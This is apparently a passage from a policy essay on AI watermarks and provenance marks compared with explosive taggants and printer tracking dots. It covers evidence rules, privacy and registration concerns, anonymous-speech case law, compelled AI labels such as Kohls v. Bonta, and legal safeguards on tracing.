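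That criticism is strongest against the DNA and isotope taggants, which had hardly any public blast tests. The plastic chip had a much better record, and a judge might well admit it again, especially if a sales record supported it. But the Fort Belvoir tests found two dynamites with the same code and some contamination from old training exercises. A defence lawyer could fairly ask how often such problems occur in casework, and nobody had published a reliable figure.

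### AI marks in court

Since December 2023, Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence has expressly required the side offering expert testimony to show that the testimony is more likely than not reliable. In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a draft Rule 707, which would apply the same standard to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert. A detector's report that a picture contains a watermark could fall under this rule. Under the normal timetable, the rule could not take effect before December 2027.

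Watermark detectors would do well on some of the *Daubert* questions. Researchers have tested them on far more examples than anyone tested taggants, and have published many of the results. The error rate is harder to establish, because it depends on the threshold, the type of content and any editing. Standards are also weak, since the EU's code of practice sets no maximum rate of false positives. Tamim and Khan's detectors missed most of the marked texts even before paraphrasing, and they concluded that text watermarks were not yet ready for forensic use. Their results are a poor guide to the best image watermarks, but a good reason to make an expert demonstrate the accuracy of the detector used in a case.

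Signed metadata raises a different legal problem. Since 2017, Rule 902(14) has let a qualified person certify that a digital copy matches the original, typically by comparing their hashes, so no witness has to appear in court just to confirm the match. The hash in a C2PA record can serve a similar purpose. But a matching hash would not have exposed the false picture from the Nikon camera. To decide whether a photograph shows a real event, a court may still need testimony from the photographer or someone who was there.

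AI companies could also be in ATF's position at the McFillin trial. Usually only the company that made a watermark has the key, so it may be the only source of expert evidence on whether the mark is present. If it also has an interest in defending its detector, the court will need a way to check that evidence. An independent laboratory could run the detector on a mixture of marked and unmarked files without telling the company which were which, much as the Office of Technology Assessment concealed the identity of the explosives at Fort Belvoir. The defence could then question the result without requiring the company to publish its key.

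## Privacy, anonymity and free-speech objections

A mark that leads police to a bomber can also lead a government to people who have done nothing wrong. The risk depends less on the mark than on the records that link it to a person. Gun owners feared that taggants would lead to lists of people who buy powder, and civil-liberties groups feared that printer dots would expose anonymous pamphleteers. AI marks can avoid naming anyone, but the companies that add them often know who asked for the content. A separate objection to laws that require visible AI labels is that they force people to say something they would rather not say.

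### Gunpowder and the fear of registration

A code in gunpowder leads to a person only if the shop recorded who bought the can. Many people who buy powder by the can use it to load their own ammunition, so a list of buyers would largely be a list of gun owners. A later government might use that list for something other than solving bombings.

NRA-ILA, the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, described in a briefing on the 1998 powder study how police would follow mandatory distribution records from the manufacturer to the original purchaser, or to the point of theft. In the same briefing, it accused the Clinton administration of trying to make criminals of gun owners who possessed untagged powder.

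The NRA has made the registration argument more openly against other marks. NRA-ILA's *Ballistic Fingerprinting* (2000) called a proposed national database of the marks that guns leave on bullets and cartridge cases "gun registration by another name". NRA-ILA's *Ammunition Serialization* (2026) attacks an Illinois bill that would require serial numbers on handgun ammunition and a government registry tracking each round. Because the bill itself would create the registry, this objection doesn't depend on predicting what a later government would do.

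Bob Walker of Handgun Control Inc., a group that campaigned for stricter gun laws, answered the objection in Salon's *The NRA* (1996). He did not see why police would visit a buyer unless the powder had been in a bomb. This fairly describes how police would use the codes, but it doesn't address other uses of the sales records. Several forensic investigators told the National Research Council that a list of local people who had recently bought the same type of powder would help them even without taggants. Police would therefore have a reason to question customers whose powder was never used in a bomb.

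Some of the controls gun owners feared already existed in some states. In 1998, Mississippi and Virginia required powder sellers to keep some records, and Illinois, Massachusetts and Michigan required some form of licence for buying, possessing or reloading powder. The records would also have been least useful for finding the people police most wanted to find. Roger Broadbent of the Virginia State Police told the National Research Council that the last step of a trace would depend on whether the buyer was willing to identify himself honestly.

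The US Firearm Owners Protection Act of 1986 leaves gun sales records with dealers and bars federal regulations that would create a central registry of guns or their owners. The act does not cover powder, but a taggant law could have adopted the same compromise by leaving powder sales records with shops and letting police request them case by case. This would not have satisfied people who objected to keeping any records at all.

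### How much of the opposition was about liberty

In public, opponents of taggants talked mostly about safety and cost. The Office of Technology Assessment recorded four objections from the hearings on the Senate bill: that it was premature, that taggants might be unsafe, that they would be extremely costly, and that they would be of little use to police. In its 1998 report on high explosives, the National Research Council sorted the concerns it had heard into six groups, of which the closest to privacy was the burden of record-keeping.

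The National Rifle Association likewise raised concerns about safety, cost, possible harm to firearms, and usefulness. In 1998 it told the powder committee that the necessary record-keeping system would be very expensive and complicated. The Council's summary mentions the American Civil Liberties Union only for its opposition to a proposal to criminalize transmitting bomb-making information.

These lists may understate the fear of registration. The 1996 law that ordered the study required it to cover safety, usefulness to police, the quality of the explosives, the environment and cost, so witnesses had good reason to discuss those subjects.

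The claim that registration was the real motive comes largely from the association's opponents. Walker made it in 1996, and The Trace (2018), a news outlet that covers gun violence, attributed it to the association's critics. An opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times (1996) reported another objection, that federal law enforcement agencies could not be trusted to conduct an impartial study.

Safety concerns are enough to explain the powder makers' opposition, because a taggant had reacted with Herco powder in the laboratory. Gun owners shared those concerns, but the association's position on other marks suggests that they were also worried about registration. The association's lobbying made the safety question harder to settle. According to The Trace, Congress responded to its pressure by barring ATF from spending money on taggant research for 13 years.

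The National Research Council thought identification taggants were unlikely to lead to privacy lawsuits, because police normally collect them from debris and do not use them to screen people. A detection marker, by contrast, can set off an alarm that leads a guard to detain and search someone. Calnan and Taslitz likewise argued that collecting identification taggants does not involve the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches and seizures. A match could help justify an arrest, but they doubted that a taggant alone would narrow the suspects to as few as three.

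That analysis covers only the particle, not the list of buyers that gun owners objected to. US courts have generally held that people have little Fourth Amendment protection for records a business keeps about them, although in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Supreme Court made an exception for extended phone-location records. Unless the taggant law had included a specific safeguard, police might have obtained a shop's list without a warrant.

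### Anonymous pamphlets

Printer codes raise a more direct free-speech problem because they mark the speech itself. Lee Tien, a lawyer at EFF, gave the example of samizdat, the underground literature of the Soviet Union, and argued that the codes make it easier for governments to find dissenters. FindLaw similarly called laser printers the modern form of the printing press.

The US Supreme Court has protected anonymous pamphlets since *Talley v. California* (1960). Manuel Talley handed out leaflets in Los Angeles calling for a boycott of businesses he accused of job discrimination. A city ordinance required handbills to show the names and addresses of the people who produced and distributed them, and a court fined him $10. The city defended the rule as a way to trace people responsible for fraud, false advertising and libel. The Supreme Court struck down the ordinance because it covered all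 handbills, not just those used for such wrongs.

In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Court ruled for a woman whom Ohio had fined $100 under a law against anonymous campaign literature. She had used her home computer to write leaflets opposing a school tax, and had signed some of them only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". The Court accepted that the state had an interest in preventing fraud and could punish it. But Ohio already had rules against false election statements, and the ban also covered leaflets that were neither false nor misleading.

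Both cases support EFF's argument against marking every page to catch a few counterfeiters. But the laws in those cases made speakers reveal their names to every reader, whereas a printer code shows readers only a serial number, if they notice it. The code therefore doesn't expose a pamphleteer to angry neighbours, though it can expose the pamphleteer to a hostile government. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Court had already recognised that disclosure to the state can be dangerous when it refused to let Alabama obtain the civil-rights group's membership lists.

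A larger obstacle is that the First Amendment restricts governments, not private companies, so a user who sued over the dots would have to show that the government was responsible for them. Peter Crean of Xerox said that no US law required the dots, which would weaken such a case, although evidence that officials pressured manufacturers could strengthen it. Introducing the dots without a law therefore avoided a public vote and made a court challenge harder.

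### The Secret Service's answer

Secret Service spokesman Eric Zahren replied in 2005 that the codes were strictly a measure against counterfeiting, according to TribLive.

In an earlier, less clear statement quoted by IT World Canada, Lorelei Pagano, a Secret Service counterfeiting specialist, said that the agency obtains information from the documents "purely in (the case of) a criminal act". According to the article, she stressed that this happened only after an alert about a forgery. *Printer Fingerprints*, a post on a legal blog, asked whether she meant any criminal act or only forgery, since leaking a classified report or sending a threat can also be a crime.

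No published evidence shows that the Secret Service broke its promise. But EFF points out that nothing in the technology limits its use to fighting counterfeiting, and in 2005 it said that no law prevented the government from abusing the information. The Secret Service's promise also doesn't bind police in the 20 or so other countries that received the decoding software. German investigators apparently used a code to help convict an arsonist, which may have been a good use, although the codes were advertised as a way to catch counterfeiters.

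A retailer's ordinary records can be enough to link a printer's serial number to a name. In 2005 OUT-LAW, a legal news service, asked the British online retailer dabs.com about the codes. The company had not known that printers marked their pages, but it used serial numbers to track products through its warehouse and on to customers, so it could find the delivery address if required.

### The European Commission's answer

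Satu Hassi, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, asked the European Commission whether printer manufacturers' practices, and what they told customers, complied with data-protection and consumer law (OUT-LAW, *Commissioner says printers could break human rights law*).

On 23 January 2008, Frattini said the European Commission knew of no specific national or European law on tracking mechanisms in colour printers and copiers (*Answer given by Mr Frattini on behalf of the Commission*). He said the tracking codes did not necessarily include personal data, but that where they made it possible to identify individuals, they might violate the rights to privacy and to the protection of personal data. He cited the European Convention on Human Rights, the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the 1995 Data Protection Directive.

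EFF was partly right to present Frattini's answer as proof that the Commission shared its concerns, but the answer was conditional. Frattini did not announce an investigation or say that any manufacturer had broken the law. He also left open the central question of whether a serial number counts as personal data when someone else holds the customer's name.

The EU's Court of Justice later held in *Breyer* (2016) that a changing internet address can be personal data for a website if the website has legal means, reasonably likely to be used, to identify the user with the internet provider's help. In a 2025 case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, the court held that coded data are not necessarily personal for everyone who receives them. By this reasoning, a printer's serial number can be personal data for a retailer that has the delivery address,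 or for police who can demand it, but meaningless to the person who picks up the leaflet. The same applies to a content number in an AI-generated picture.

### What AI marks record about people

AI marks can be much less personal than printer codes. Under the European Commission's guidelines, providers should not process information about the creator for marking. Other rules call for more detail about the content, but none of the rules in the table requires the mark to include a user's name.

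| | In the mark | Records and access |
|---|---|---|
| EU | A sign that AI made or altered the content | Article 50 requires no log of users |
| C2PA | A person's identity is optional | Left to the company |
| California | Provider, system and version, time, unique identifier | Public detector may not reveal or keep personal provenance data |
| China | Provider's name or code, content number | Six-month logs of who received content without a visible label |

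California's definition of personal provenance data includes device or service information that someone could reasonably associate with a particular user. A provider's detector may show which AI system made a picture, but it must withhold personal provenance data. The law also limits how long a provider may keep files submitted for checking. This protects people who check pictures as well as those who make them, because a journalist who uploads a leaked picture to a detector reveals which story she is working on.

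China comes closest to full traceability. Besides the six-month logs, separate rules that took effect in 2023 require services that generate synthetic media to verify users' real identities. The hidden label does not have to name anyone, because the provider can already connect the content to a person.

WITNESS, a human-rights group that helps people film abuses, has argued that provenance records should show how someone made a piece of media rather than who made it. Someone who films police violence may need to prove that the video is genuine while staying anonymous. C2PA has moved in this direction since 2024 by focusing its core specification on the hardware or software that signed a file. People who want to add their names can use a separate extension.

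Leaving a person's name out of a mark does not always keep them anonymous. If a camera signs every picture with the same key, anyone who connects one picture to its owner can connect the rest, much as the unchanging dots on Ricoh printouts link pages from the same machine. Google's Pixel 10 avoids this by using a different signing key for each picture.

EFF has criticized AI marks largely over whether they work, but its privacy argument against printer tracking dots would apply fully to a watermark that contained an account number. Such a watermark is easy to make, since 30 bits can number about 1.07 billion accounts and the hidden message in SynthID-O has 136 bits.

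The best argument for traceability comes from cases where the content itself does the harm. A girl whose classmate has made a sexual deepfake of her gains little from a label saying that AI made it, because she already knows it is fake. She needs to know who made it, and an account number embedded in the image might lead to that person. But the service would also embed account numbers in every harmless picture and political cartoon its users make.

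### When the provider keeps logs

A mark without personal data can still lead to a person if the provider keeps records linking outputs to accounts. Suppose someone uses an AI service to make a picture mocking a minister and posts it under a false name. The watermark shows only which company's model made the picture. But the police can ask that company to search its stored pictures for a match and find the account that made it, which may be linked to a phone number or payment card.

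The result depends on both the mark and the records.

| What the mark contains | Company stores outputs with accounts | Company keeps accounts but no record of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| "AI made this" | Company can search for the picture | Trail ends at the company |
| Content number | Company can look up the number | Number matches nothing |
| Account number | Identifies the account at once | Still identifies the account |

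A content number stops identifying anyone once the company deletes the records that connect it to an account. An account number identifies the user for as long as the company knows who owns the account. This is a strong reason to prefer content numbers, or no number at all.

The time of creation can narrow the search even if the company has not stored the picture. A service that makes 10 million pictures a day averages about 116 a second. If the mark records the time to the second and the company logs when each account used the service, the police can get a list of roughly a hundred accounts. A second clue, such as the city the picture came from, could reduce the list to one.

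Police may not need a watermark to trace text. A passage of 200 words is almost always unique, so a company that stores conversations can search for it. In a child-abuse investigation that became public in 2025, US agents used a warrant to ask OpenAI for the account behind ChatGPT prompts that a suspect had shared with an undercover officer. The agents identified him from other clues.

The main privacy risk often comes from logs that companies keep for billing, security or training, whether or not a law requires marking. A marking law adds to that risk because investigators can use the mark to find out which company to ask. It can also give companies a reason to store more. For example, a company may keep a copy or fingerprint of each output so that it can recognise its content after someone has stripped the marks.

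### Compelled labels

A visible label changes the message, whereas a hidden mark conveys nothing to most viewers. Americans who object to a visible label can invoke the First Amendment's protection against compelled speech.

The best-known case concerns Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos. In 2024 he posted a parody campaign ad with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice. California then passed AB 2839, which prohibited certain deceptive election content and allowed parody only with a label. In a video, the label had to be at least as large as any other text, and Kohls argued that it would fill his screen.

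In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 in October 2024, leaving in force only a spoken disclosure rule for audio recordings. He accepted that California had a serious interest in protecting elections but found that the law restricted far too much speech and that its label requirement was too burdensome for parody. In August 2025 he struck down the law on First Amendment grounds.

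That month he also struck down AB 2655, which required large platforms to block or label deceptive election content. He ruled that it conflicted with Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what users post, so the decision doesn't settle whether such a requirement would violate the First Amendment. Both rulings came from a trial court, so they don't bind other judges.

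Kohls also challenged a Minnesota law against election deepfakes. In January 2025 a federal judge denied his request to block it, finding that he lacked standing to sue because the law did not cover his labelled parodies. The judge did not decide whether Minnesota could have required him to add the label.

These cases are a poor guide to California's AI Transparency Act. AB 2839 made speakers put a large warning on their own political messages, while the Transparency Act makes companies add a hidden record of how their product made the content and lets users decide whether to include a visible label. A court might compare the Act's requirement with the disclosures allowed in *Zauderer* (1985), where the Supreme Court held that states may require factual, uncontroversial information in advertising if the rule is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome.

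*Zauderer* is an imperfect comparison because it concerned advertising, and many AI pictures are not commercial speech. A challenger could argue that the picture belongs to the user and that the state is attaching its own message to it. A defender could answer that the mark describes the tool and leaves the picture's visible content unchanged. That answer would be less convincing if the hidden record contained an account number, because the anonymity objection in *Talley* and *McIntyre* would then apply too.

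The EU has tried to avoid the problem that defeated California's parody rule. For evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works, the AI Act requires only that people disclose a deepfake in a way that does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work. For example, a satirist can mention AI in the credits or description if viewers will notice it there. But someone who copies only the clip may leave the disclosure behind.

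### Safeguards

Publishing what an AI watermark contains would answer part of EFF's complaint about printers, and a company can do this without publishing the key. But outsiders usually cannot decode a keyed watermark the way EFF decoded the printer dots, so they need an auditor to check the company's description. The auditor could request similar pictures from many accounts and see whether the decoded message changes with the account. The test would have to include ordinary customers' accounts, because a company could treat test accounts differently.

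Limits on what tracing can be used for need to be in law, since an agency can change or reinterpret a promise. A rule that allowed tracing only for listed offences would have removed the ambiguity in Pagano's statement. Companies and police could then publish the number of tracing requests for each offence, which would show whether a system built to catch counterfeiters was also being used to trace leakers. Nobody has published such figures for printers.

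Courts can control whether a mark is traced to a person's name. Under the US Stored Communications Act, police can often get a subscriber's name with a subpoena, but they generally need a warrant for the content of messages. It is less clear how the act applies to some AI services. Requiring only a subpoena is weak protection when police already have a political image and lack only its author's name, because the name is then the most sensitive fact.

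Some US courts make plaintiffs in civil cases meet extra requirements before they can unmask an anonymous critic. In *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey appeals court required the plaintiff to try to notify the anonymous poster, identify the statements at issue and produce evidence for the claim. The judge must then weigh the strength of the case against the right to speak anonymously. Legislators could apply a similar test to requests for AI logs, with an exception to the notice rule when a warning would endanger someone or lead to the destruction of evidence.

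Deletion is the most reliable safeguard, because a company can't hand over records it no longer has. But a court can order the company to stop deleting them. In May 2025, in a copyright lawsuit brought by The New York Times and other publishers, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including many that users had deleted themselves. The general duty to keep new conversations ended that September. A short retention period limits how much such an order can capture, but gives victims less time to come forward.

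A company can also keep a fingerprint of each output without storing which account asked for it. This would let it confirm later that its model made a picture. It would also have to remove precise times that someone could match with its usage logs. Such a system would satisfy a law meant only to establish whether AI made something. It would protect the person who mocked the minister, and also the boy who made the deepfake of his classmate, unless the police could find him another way.
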